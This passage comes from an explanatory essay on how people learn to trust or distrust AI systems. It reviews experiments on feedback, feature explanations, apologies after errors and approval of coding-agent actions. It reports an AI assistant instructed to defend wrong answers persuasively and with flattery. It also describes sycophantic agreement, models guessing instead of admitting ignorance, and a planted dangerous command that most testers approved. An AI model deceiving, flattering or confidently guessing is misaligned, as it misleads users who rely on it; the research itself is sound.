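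The behavioural measure, though, can suggest that reliance fell when it didn't. Someone who ignored the AI and rated every applicant correctly would match its accurate scores and be far from its inaccurate ones, so the distance between their ratings and the AI's would grow even though their reliance had not changed. The trust ratings don't have this problem, but participants answered the questions about trust and expectation together, and a person who disagreed with a score may simply have marked both down. Hunsicker and colleagues had also planned to treat perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, and switched to violated expectations only while writing the paper.

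Half the participants also saw a chart showing how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had raised or lowered the score. The charts for inaccurate scores contained the same bias as the scores. One showed an above-average grade counting strongly against an applicant, a mistake anyone could find by checking the CV. But participants who saw these charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than those who saw no chart. The charts made people feel they understood the system better (3.04 versus 2.58 out of 5), but did not make inaccurate scores detectably more surprising or change reported trust.

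In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), participants tried to detect deepfakes, with AI advice shown either alongside the question or after they had made a first evaluation. The timing of the advice did not affect their performance. A computational model of their decisions indicated that trust changed during the task and affected how willing they were to agree with the AI, depending on how capable they expected it to be.

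Outcomes still matter. In the Bayesian benchmark, an outcome changes a belief only if it differs from what the user expected, so its effect depends on that expectation. To separate the effects of expectations and outcomes, researchers could describe the same system more favourably to one group than to another, then show both groups identical results. If trust follows surprise, the group given the more favourable description should lose more trust after the same failure.

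### When an AI corrects an expert

People do lose trust in a human who makes a mistake if they expected that person to be an expert. In Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic advisor. For some, the advisor initially missed an invalid course, then found the mistake by checking a rule book, asked an AI system that found it, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

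The advisor's mistake lowered trust in the advisor on every measure and made participants less willing to use the advisor again. The AI's corrections did not detectably raise trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues suggest that people still held the advisor responsible, and that a correction also shows that the advisor needed correcting.

A simpler explanation is high expectations. Suppose a student expects both the advisor and the AI to be right 90 percent of the time, and gives each expectation the weight of ten past observations. One failure lowers the student's estimate for the advisor to 82 percent, while one success raises the estimate for the AI only to 91 percent. A rating scale could easily miss a change of 1 point. People may also expect software to succeed at checking courses against fixed rules.

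The finding that the AI gained no extra trust is not very secure either. Only 109 participants rated the AI, each after a single interaction, and it was right whenever it intervened. Kim and colleagues report Bayesian tests that support their null results, but these tests assess whether it mattered how the AI became involved, not whether making a correction earned it trust.

### Errors on easy questions

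A mistake on an easy question can justify a larger loss of trust than a mistake on a hard one. Suppose the letting agent may have bought either of two systems and thinks them equally likely. The better one gets 99 percent of easy questions and 70 percent of hard ones right. The worse one gets 80 and 50 percent right. Before seeing any answers, she should expect 60 percent accuracy on hard questions. Bayes' rule then gives:

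| First answer she sees | Chance that she has the better system | Expected accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right, easy question | 55% | 61% |
| Wrong, easy question | 5% | 51% |
| Right, hard question | 58% | 62% |
| Wrong, hard question | 38% | 58% |

The easy failure lowers trust by 9 points because the better system almost never makes such a mistake, while an easy success raises it by only 1 point because both systems usually get easy questions right. This reasoning works only if questions that are easy for people are also easy for the AI. A system that miscounts the days in a notice period may still summarise case law very well, in which case a user who stops using it for both tasks has lost too much trust.

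*Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) tested whether people generalise in this way. The 300 participants judged a simulated AI's labels for pictures of either animals or shapes, and received no feedback. Half the pictures were familiar, such as cats or rectangles, so people could spot mistakes. The rest were obscure animals or invented shapes, on which participants did no better than guessing.

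People were more likely to accept the AI's label for an unfamiliar picture if it had labelled the previous familiar one correctly. The odds were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals, enough to raise a 50 percent acceptance rate to about 61 or 62 percent. However, most of the AI's mistakes came in the middle third of the session, so part of this effect may reflect a general loss of trust during that period rather than a reaction to the last answer.

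People who know a subject notice more of a system's failures in it, so they lose more trust. This protects experts from over-reliance, but experts and novices can then form different opinions of the system from the same answers. An accountant who asks an AI about both tax and medicine will see most of its tax mistakes and few of its medical ones, and may wrongly conclude that it is better at medicine.

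### Early mistakes

In a 2020 experiment, Nourani, King and Ragan had participants review an image classifier that made its mistakes either at the beginning or at the end. Overall accuracy was the same in both cases. Among people who knew the subject, early mistakes lowered trust for the rest of the session. Novices tended to over-rely on the classifier because they lacked the knowledge to spot its errors.

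If a system's reliability is fixed, the order of its mistakes should not affect a user's final belief, but it does affect the user's beliefs along the way. Suppose an ideal updater starts out believing that a system is 70 percent reliable, gives that belief the weight of ten observations, and then sees eight successes and two failures. The final belief is 75 percent in either order, but the average belief over the ten trials is 67 percent if the failures come first and 78 percent if they come last. A researcher who averages trust over a session could mistake this difference for an irrational attachment to first impressions.

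Early failures can also do lasting damage to trust, because a user who stops using the system never sees its later successes. Laboratory experiments may underestimate this damage because participants usually have to keep using the system until the end.

Late mistakes can matter more when users suspect that a system has changed, because its earlier results are then weaker evidence of how it performs now. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) examines this kind of recency bias. First impressions and recent results can both influence trust, and which matters more probably depends on whether users think the system has stayed the same.

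### Mistakes that harm the user

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advisers, predicts that people will trust an adviser less after it loses their money than after it makes a successful investment. The prediction is based on the idea that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones. But anyone who learns from outcomes will trust an adviser less after a failure than after a success. To show that losses affect trust more strongly than gains, researchers would need to compare how far trust falls after a failure with how far it rises after a success, starting from the same expectation.

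The size of a loss can properly change reliance even if it says nothing about how often the system fails. Suppose that following a right recommendation earns an investor 10 dollars and following a wrong one loses 100. Following the system pays only if:

chance of being right > loss ÷ (loss + gain) = 100 ÷ 110 = 91%

If one failure lowers the investor's belief from 93 to 90 percent, the investor should stop following the recommendations altogether. Someone who saw only this behaviour might conclude that trust had collapsed, when it had fallen by 3 percentage points. In Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, people also relied less on advice after it had made their answers worse.

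### Regaining trust

The experiment by Pareek and colleagues also tested how trust recovers. The AI was 80 percent accurate in the first ten trials, 20 percent in the next ten and 80 percent in the last ten. Before the last ten, four groups each saw a different message from the AI, which was an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better or a notice that its model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. Each group had 30 people for each task, and participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale after every ten trials.

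Average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals when accuracy dropped. It recovered only partly in the groups without a message. The comparisons that Pareek and colleagues report imply these differences in final trust from having no message:

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
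| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the model update was clearly better than no message. Pareek and colleagues also describe the apology as effective, but they report a clear advantage for it only over the denial. Some participants saw regret in the apology, while others objected that an AI has no feelings to apologise with. Participants found the denial deceptive because they had seen the mistakes themselves.

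Partial recovery without a message need not mean that people were holding a grudge. Consider an ideal updater who can check every answer and assumes that the AI's reliability is fixed. This person starts with an estimate of 70 percent and gives it the weight of ten observations. The estimate is 75 percent after the first ten trials, 57 percent after the next ten and 63 percent after the last ten. It ends below 75 percent because the AI has been right in only 18 of the 30 trials. A user who believes that the model was replaced after the 20th trial should disregard the first 20 trials, and would return to 75 percent.

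A claimed update can therefore restore trust for a good reason, since old failures may no longer be relevant. But trust rose above its original level after the update message, although the AI was no more accurate than at the start. Participants didn't give a percentage estimate, so we can't tell whether they trusted it too little at first or too much at the end.

### Repair and calibration

All five groups saw equally accurate answers in the last ten trials, so the differences in their final trust came from the messages. The message claiming an update happened to come before a real improvement in accuracy. If accuracy had stayed at 20 percent, the same message might have raised trust when people needed to be cautious. Pareek and colleagues did not test that condition. They measured how the messages affected trust ratings, not how often people accepted the AI's labels.

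How much a provider's message should change a user's belief depends on how much more often providers send it after a successful fix than after a failed one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a fault has been fixed. If providers announce an update after 90 percent of successful fixes and 30 percent of failed ones, the announcement should raise the user's estimate to 67 percent. If providers apologize equally often whether or not the fault has been fixed, an apology should leave the estimate at 40 percent, and any trust it adds has no basis in the system's reliability.

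Explaining a failure can also raise trust too much. In the camouflage studies, people who learned why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Kim and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that feedback about a system's limitations helps people avoid both over-reliance and disuse. Both effects are possible, depending on whether the explanation helps users recognise the cases where the system fails.

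If the letting agent receives only an excuse for the two wrong answers about deposits, she may trust the system on deposits again. If the provider instead warns her that the system uses outdated deposit rules, she can check its answers about deposits and keep relying on the others.

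## What happens when users do not learn whether the AI was right

A user who never finds out whether an AI system's answers were right has no successes or failures to count, so c and f in the Bayesian formula both stay at zero. The user's estimate should therefore stay at its starting value, however many questions they ask. A letting agent who expected 80 percent accuracy on her first day should still expect it a year later, unless she has other evidence of how good the answers were.

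### An assistant that was always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people can learn an assistant's reliability from conversation alone. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half wrong. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

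The researchers told the assistant which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched answers. The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 students in the second did not.

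| Assistant's first four answers | Students who switched in the fifth conversation, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, students followed an assistant that had been wrong four times as readily as one that had been right four times.

The 61 percent may not be plain over-reliance, even though these students had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row, because they knew little about the fifth question. Their average confidence in their own answer was 21 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Jones and colleagues calculated that 40 percent would have switched by chance. Someone who is only guessing should follow any adviser they expect to be right more than half the time. A student who starts out expecting 80 percent accuracy, as firmly as if they had seen the assistant get 8 of 10 questions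 right, would still expect 57 percent accuracy (8 of 14) after four failures. This helps explain why most of these students followed the assistant despite rating it poorly for reliability.

Without feedback, students followed the always-right and always-wrong assistants equally often but rated them differently. When asked how often the assistant had been wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. However, they also gave the half-right assistant 4.0, and in the third experiment such ratings differed only when students received feedback. Even with feedback, students could not tell why the assistant was wrong. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) as to have been told to argue for wrong answers (5.9).

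### Conversations and one-line hints

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their students may have differed. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. About half of them got a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons, instead of a conversation. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

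| Form of advice | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of switching by roughly five for hints and roughly eight for conversations, and the main analysis could not distinguish the two effects. Students apparently learned whether this source tended to be right, much as they would with a barometer. Conversation made the advice more persuasive, but there is little evidence that it built a special kind of trust.

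Participants' reliance on AI started high. In the fourth experiment, they gave up their own answer in 83 percent of the first conversations in which an AI disagreed with them. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI assistants starts high and is lost rather than gained, but the table above also shows a gain. Feedback raised switching from 38 to 67 percent when the assistant had been right, and lowered it from 48 to 21 percent when the assistant had been wrong. With 39 to 61 students in each group, chance is unlikely to explain either change.

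The fourth experiment does not clearly support the conclusion. Switching rose from 83 percent in the first conversation to 90 percent in the last, a difference that could be due to chance, but about 80 percent of the claims in the first conversations were true, compared with half in the last. A comparison that balanced true and false claims found a rise from 74 to 90 percent. It seems safer to say that high initial reliance leaves little room for an increase.

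### Human advisers

The fourth experiment also compared AI with human advisers. The 263 decision-makers, recruited online, talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant whom the researchers had told which answer to defend. Everyone received feedback. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90 percent of people after four right answers and 55 percent after two right and two wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

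Participants noticed that the advisers with good records had made fewer errors, whether human or AI, but they rated only the AI as more reliable for it. This may be because many of the human advisers explained right answers badly, so it would be hasty to conclude that people ignore a human adviser's record. When the human advisers defended a true claim, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One wrote that the helium in a balloon makes it "defy gravity". A listener who learns that this adviser's answer was right may reasonably attribute it to luck.

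All four experiments used short sessions of five conversations, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. The evidence on missing feedback comes entirely from students at one American university. The assistants were GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both older than the leading systems of late 2026. They had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to say false things. An AI that is wrong by accident may defend its mistake less skilfully or drop it as soon as the user objects.

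### Judging the argument

People could partly judge the assistant's arguments without knowing its record. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, students who disagreed with the assistant switched 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. That gives a d′ of about 0.8, twice the 0.4 from the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. The difference was much smaller in the third experiment, where students without feedback switched in 65 percent of first conversations when the assistant was right and 59 percent when it was wrong.

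Students felt sure of their answers to the questions in these first conversations. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true claims were 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to people whose confidence was 90 out of 100, but only 1 point more persuasive to those whose confidence was 50. People often consult an AI because they do not know the answer, which is when they are least able to spot a bad argument. Participants' confidence was also unreliable, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

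Some of this apparent judgement may have come from the AI giving in. It abandoned its position in 8 percent of conversations in which it defended a false claim, but in only one of 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Without those conversations, the overall advantage of true claims was slightly smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = .053), though it still grew with people's confidence. GPT-5 never gave in during the fourth experiment, so newer models may not give users this protection.

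Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not. When the assistant's opening message contained flattery, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for what the participant had written first. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

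Students without feedback resisted many false claims early on, yet went on to trust the assistant that had made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. The study's design could also explain the result. The first four questions were always two that the student had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong therefore each agreed with the student on two questions and disagreed on two, so even a student who kept a perfect count of agreements could not have told them apart.

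### Agreement in place of feedback

Lu and Yin (2021) found that people without performance feedback relied more on a model that agreed with them on questions they felt sure about. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which reanalyses data from one of their experiments, reports that the model agreed with participants 80 or 50 percent of the time and was right 80 or 50 percent of the time, in all four combinations. Outside such an experiment, agreement can be informative, because someone who knows part of a subject can compare the AI's answers on that part with their own.

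Pescetelli and Yeung also varied agreement and accuracy separately, in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018). Without feedback, participants reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, but not in advisers who were more accurate. Accuracy did affect how participants' confidence changed after they heard the advice, but agreement affected it more. Agreement still influenced participants who received feedback, although they should no longer have needed it to judge the advisers.

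For a two-choice question, it is possible to calculate how much agreement reveals. If a user is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement if the AI is 50% accurate | If it is 80% accurate | If it is 100% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 50% | 56% | 60% |
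| 90% | 50% | 74% | 90% |

A user who is right 90 percent of the time can tell a good system from a poor one after a modest number of questions. A user who is right 60 percent of the time needs far more, and a user who is guessing cannot tell them apart. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment were in effect guessing, because the researchers had chosen questions on which exactly half of each student's answers were right. The experiment shows what happens when people have neither feedback nor useful knowledge of their own, and users who know more may do better.

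The calculation also explains why people should give more weight to agreement on questions they feel sure about. Pescetelli and Yeung compared learning models and found that a model that weighted agreement by the person's own confidence could distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. A model based on consensus strongly favoured advisers who agreed with the person and could barely distinguish the two.

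### When the user and the AI share an error

The formula assumes independent errors. Suppose a rule about deposits changed last year and the letting agent missed the change. She answers 100 yes-or-no questions, getting all 20 on deposits wrong and the other 80 right, and is equally sure of every answer. She tries two AI systems. One learned the old deposit rule and makes exactly her mistakes. The other learned the new rule and gets 18 of the 20 deposit questions and 72 of the other 80 right.

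| AI system | Actual accuracy | Agreement with the agent | Accuracy she infers if she trusts her own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the old rule | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Learned the new rule | 90% | 74% | 74% |

The user will prefer the worse system, over-trusting it by 20 points and under-trusting the better one by 16. Weighting agreement by her confidence does not help, because she is as sure of the outdated rule as she is of everything else. She will rely on the worse system most for deposits, where it never corrects her.

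A user and an AI are likely to make the same errors when they learned from the same textbooks or websites. An assistant that adapts its answers to the user's opinions creates a similar problem, because its agreement then reflects only what the user already thought.

### Implausible answers and signs of confidence

People can recognise some wrong answers without knowing the right one. In a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), participants guessed the years of historical events and received advice in the form of a best guess and a range. They learned to distinguish better advisers from worse ones without feedback. According to the proposed explanations that Jones and colleagues describe, a range such as 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea of the date, as does a guess of 1450 for the signing of the American constitution. A guess of 1778 fits what many people half remember,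 so it gives them some reason to trust the adviser.

The constitution dates from 1787, so even the plausible guess is off by nine years. Judging answers by their plausibility catches large mistakes but misses small ones, and it works poorly for two-choice questions, where the wrong answer is often as plausible as the right one. An AI can also make an implausible answer sound more plausible by giving fluent reasons for it.

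An adviser's apparent confidence is a useful sign only if confident advice is right more often than hesitant advice. Jones and colleagues interpret Pescetelli and Yeung's results as showing that people trust advisers who agree with them confidently. Confident agreement combines two useful signs, but it would not help the letting agent, because a system that had learned the old rule could be as confident about it as she is.

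### Errors that nobody reports

In everyday use, people usually learn how some of the AI's answers turned out, but often late, and those answers are seldom a representative sample. Financial or career advice may take years to prove good or bad, and a job application can fail for many reasons besides a poor covering letter. If a user learns the outcome six months after the answer, the provider may have replaced the model by then, so the outcome would be evidence only about the old model.

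The most misleading case is one in which users hear about some failures and take silence for success. If a system is right with probability q and the user discovers a share d of its errors, then:

apparent accuracy = 1 − (1 − q) × d

If the letting agent assumes that every undisputed answer is correct, a system that is 80 percent accurate will appear to be 94 percent accurate when tenants dispute 30 percent of its wrong answers. It will look better than a system that is 90 percent accurate but whose errors all come to light. By Bayes' rule, the absence of a complaint should raise her confidence in a particular answer only from 80 percent to 0.80 ÷ 0.94, or 85 percent.

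Current models differ greatly in how often they give a wrong answer instead of admitting that they do not know. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that, on a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

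When a system declines to answer, the user can see immediately that it has failed, while a wrong answer looks like any other. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first gives a wrong answer 59 percent of the time and the second 4 percent, and otherwise they decline to answer. The first model then gives about 12 wrong answers and the second about 1, which is about 13 percent of the answers the first gives and 1 percent of those the second gives. A user who switches between them should change how much they trust an unqualified answer, but the wording of the answers may not prompt them to.

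A model with a higher guessing rate can still give fewer wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that can answer 95 correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 3 wrong answers, while one that can answer only 50 correctly and guesses on 11 percent of the rest gives 5 or 6.

### What users question in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined how often people question AI answers in ordinary use. They analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, from two collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted the replies by whether they accepted the answer, asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed it.

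Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of these replies. This figure may understate how often users check answers, because the records do not show whether a user opened a source or looked the answer up elsewhere. It may also overstate how often people question answers in general, because it leaves out answers to which the user never replied.

The figure also does not show whether people questioned the answers that were wrong, because Biswas and Lin did not measure accuracy. When a user asks "Are you sure?", the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake, so reassurance from it is much weaker evidence than confirmation from an independent source.

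The answers did little to help users check them. About 32 percent were flagged as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3 percent contained a web address. The flagging was right only about two-thirds of the time, but even after correcting for this, answers with such appeals outnumbered those with an address by about 16 to 1. The saved records may be missing some links that users saw on screen.

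People who questioned one answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of this difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. Those estimates ranged from about 3 points less likely to about 8 points more likely, which is little evidence that one doubtful answer makes users more wary of the next. Questioning was concentrated in particular conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70 percent of answers. These users may have been more sceptical in general, or they may have received worse answers.

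### Code that runs

Programmers get faster feedback than most users because they can run what the AI has written. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which volunteers used coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 percent of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5 percent. They objected much more often than users in ordinary conversations, where the rate was 28.7 percent. This is consistent with visible failures prompting objections, although the two studies define an objection differently.

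Running a program reveals some errors, such as a button that does not work, but may never reveal others, such as a flaw that lets a stranger read the database. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, users kept 65 percent of what it produced, compared with 56 percent in sessions where they shared the writing. Yet an automated scan found about 3.2 times as many new security weaknesses per line in code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything. Baumann and colleagues note that users may have kept more code because it suited their needs better or because they examined it less. The projects may also have differed in ways that affect security.

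### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People can know how every task turned out and still be wrong about whether the AI helped. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. The study concerns the AI's usefulness rather than the accuracy of its answers, but the developers faced the same problem of learning from experience.

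| Stage | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

After the study, the developers' estimate had moved only 4 points towards the measured result, from a starting error of 43 points. They could see when they had finished a task, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they needed to know to correct their estimate. Each developer had done about 15 tasks of different kinds, too few to work this out from memory.

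The measured slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, reported on a larger experiment that began in August 2025. The ten developers who returned from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new developers took 4 percent less. METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others refused to take part.

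Those refusals also hurt the developers' own calibration. The developers who expect the most from AI are the least willing to work without it, so they miss the chance to compare working with and without AI, which could correct their expectations.

In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures, and could inspect public work by two. They judged that both had overstated the gain. The survey does not establish how large the typical overestimate is, because nobody timed the respondents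 with and without AI.

### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also ask people to approve actions before they see any result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users.

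Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures do not show that experienced users watch more closely. Once users switch approval off, they can no longer object by refusing a request, only by interrupting, so the same number of objections would produce more interruptions. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the agent, leaving the more satisfied users in the experienced group. The data also do not show which unapproved actions were mistakes, so we cannot tell from them whether trust grew in line with reliability.

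A later announcement from Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives some evidence on how well people distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Users approved 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act, though they rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed. That approval rate would be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless, so the company tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it.

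If testers otherwise approved requests as often as ordinary users do, these rates imply a d′ of about 0.8. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Still, most testers approved a command they could have recognised as dangerous by reading it.

Users refused about 17 percent of requests early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Some decline in attention is reasonable. A user who starts by expecting one request in 20 to be dangerous, and gives that expectation the weight of 20 observations, should expect about one in 70 after 50 harmless requests. But users seldom learn whether a request was harmless. If an approved command sends a password to a stranger and nothing visible happens, the user will count it as another safe request.

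It is also unclear whether people who are careful with an agent's code are equally careful with its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have studied the two separately, even though the same developer now has to judge both within one task. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Developers who keep that setting approve far fewer individual actions and must judge the agent mainly by the work it delivers.

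## Explanations and outcome feedback compared

Developers can help users judge an AI system by explaining its answers or by later showing whether they were right. Suppose the letting agent asks whether a landlord may keep part of a deposit. An explanation might list the facts that most affected the AI's answer, such as a missing inventory. Outcome feedback would be the ruling that later settled the dispute.

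The agent sees the explanation before she decides, but it helps her judge the answer only if she can recognise a bad reason. How plausible a reason sounds doesn't always match whether the answer is right. Feedback doesn't require this skill, because the ruling shows whether the answer was right. But the ruling comes after she has decided, so it can help only with later cases.

### How feature explanations work

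Many experiments use explanations based on a prediction's features, the separate facts the model receives. An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the model's predictions as a whole.

Suppose a model predicts whether two people who met at a speed-dating event will want a second date. Its average prediction is 40 percent, but for one couple it predicts 76 percent. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose its only features are how attractive the two people found each other and how many interests they share.

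SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the extra 36 points between the features. It compares what the model predicts with and without each of them:

| Features the model has | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Attractiveness only | 60% |
| Shared interests only | 50% |
| Both | 76% |

Attractiveness adds 20 points if the model gets it first and 26 if it already has shared interests. SHAP takes the average, 23. Shared interests add 10 points if they come first and 16 if they come second, for an average of 13. The two averages add up to 36. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order.

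Researchers can turn these local results into a global explanation by averaging the size of each feature's contribution over many couples. If attractiveness adds 23 points for one couple, subtracts 15 for another and adds 10 for a third, its average importance is 16.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, produces local explanations differently. It generates many made-up couples who differ slightly from the real one, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the most weight to the couples closest to the real one. The formula might show that one more point of attractiveness would add 6 percentage points to the prediction for this couple, though it might add only 1 percentage point for another couple.

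Neither method compares the prediction with the actual outcome. If the model gives attractiveness too much weight, an accurate chart will show that weight, but a user who doesn't know the right weight will see nothing wrong with it.

### The speed-dating experiments

The most direct comparison of explanations with feedback is the speed-dating study, which Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) published in full as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people from one online recruitment service and 711 from another. Participants read about 12 couples, the first two for practice, and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. The descriptions gave each person's age and race, their ratings of each other on six qualities and a score for shared interests. Participants then went through the couples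 again, saw the AI's prediction for each and could revise their own.

Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned participants to six groups. A third of the participants saw no explanation, a third saw a global chart made with SHAP, and a third saw a local chart made with LIME. The global chart listed each factor's importance, such as 12 percent for the woman's attractiveness. The local chart also showed whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction for that couple. Within each third, half the participants also learned, after every revised prediction, whether the couple had matched.

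The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice and repeated the analysis with different minimum gaps between the participant's first estimate and the AI's prediction. The table gives the effects for both experiments combined, in standard deviations, with 95 percent intervals. Each central figure is the midpoint of its interval.

| Effect on weight of advice | Gaps of at least 5 points | Gaps of at least 20 points |
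|---|---|---|
| Feedback, without an explanation | 0.19 (0.12 to 0.27) | 0.30 (0.19 to 0.42) |
| Global chart, without feedback | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Local chart, without feedback | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.26) |
| Interaction of feedback and global chart | −0.01 (−0.11 to 0.10) | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) |
| Interaction of feedback and local chart | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | −0.06 (−0.22 to 0.11) |

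Feedback raised reliance two to four times as much as the charts did, and its effect was clear in both experiments at every minimum gap. Ahn and colleagues conclude that explanations led to no robust improvement in trust. This is fair if "robust" means consistent across minimum gaps, but the charts may well have increased reliance a little. The local chart had a small, statistically detectable effect with minimum gaps of 5 and 20 points, but not with 10.

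The interaction rows show how much the effect of a chart changed when people also received feedback. Ahn and colleagues had expected feedback to matter most for people without an explanation, but found no clear sign of this. However, the intervals are wide, so the experiments can't rule out that feedback makes the local chart redundant. With a minimum gap of 5 points, the central estimates imply that this chart added 0.08 without feedback and almost nothing with it.

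Feedback may also have changed how participants judged their own ability to predict. In the first experiment, the feedback screen listed the participant's prediction and the AI's side by side, with a score for each. Someone who kept scoring 0.76 while the AI scored 0.92 had reason to rely on it more, even if they had always expected it to do well. In the second experiment, participants saw only the outcome, but they could still work out whether their prediction or the AI's was closer.

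Ahn and colleagues also planned to measure self-reported trust, but the only self-reported measure they give results for is how easy participants found the system to understand. The average rating was above 4 out of 5 in 11 of the 12 groups, so confusion about the charts probably does not explain their small effect on reliance. Without the trust ratings, it is unclear whether feedback changed people's stated trust in the AI as much as it changed their reliance on it.

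### After the advice has hurt

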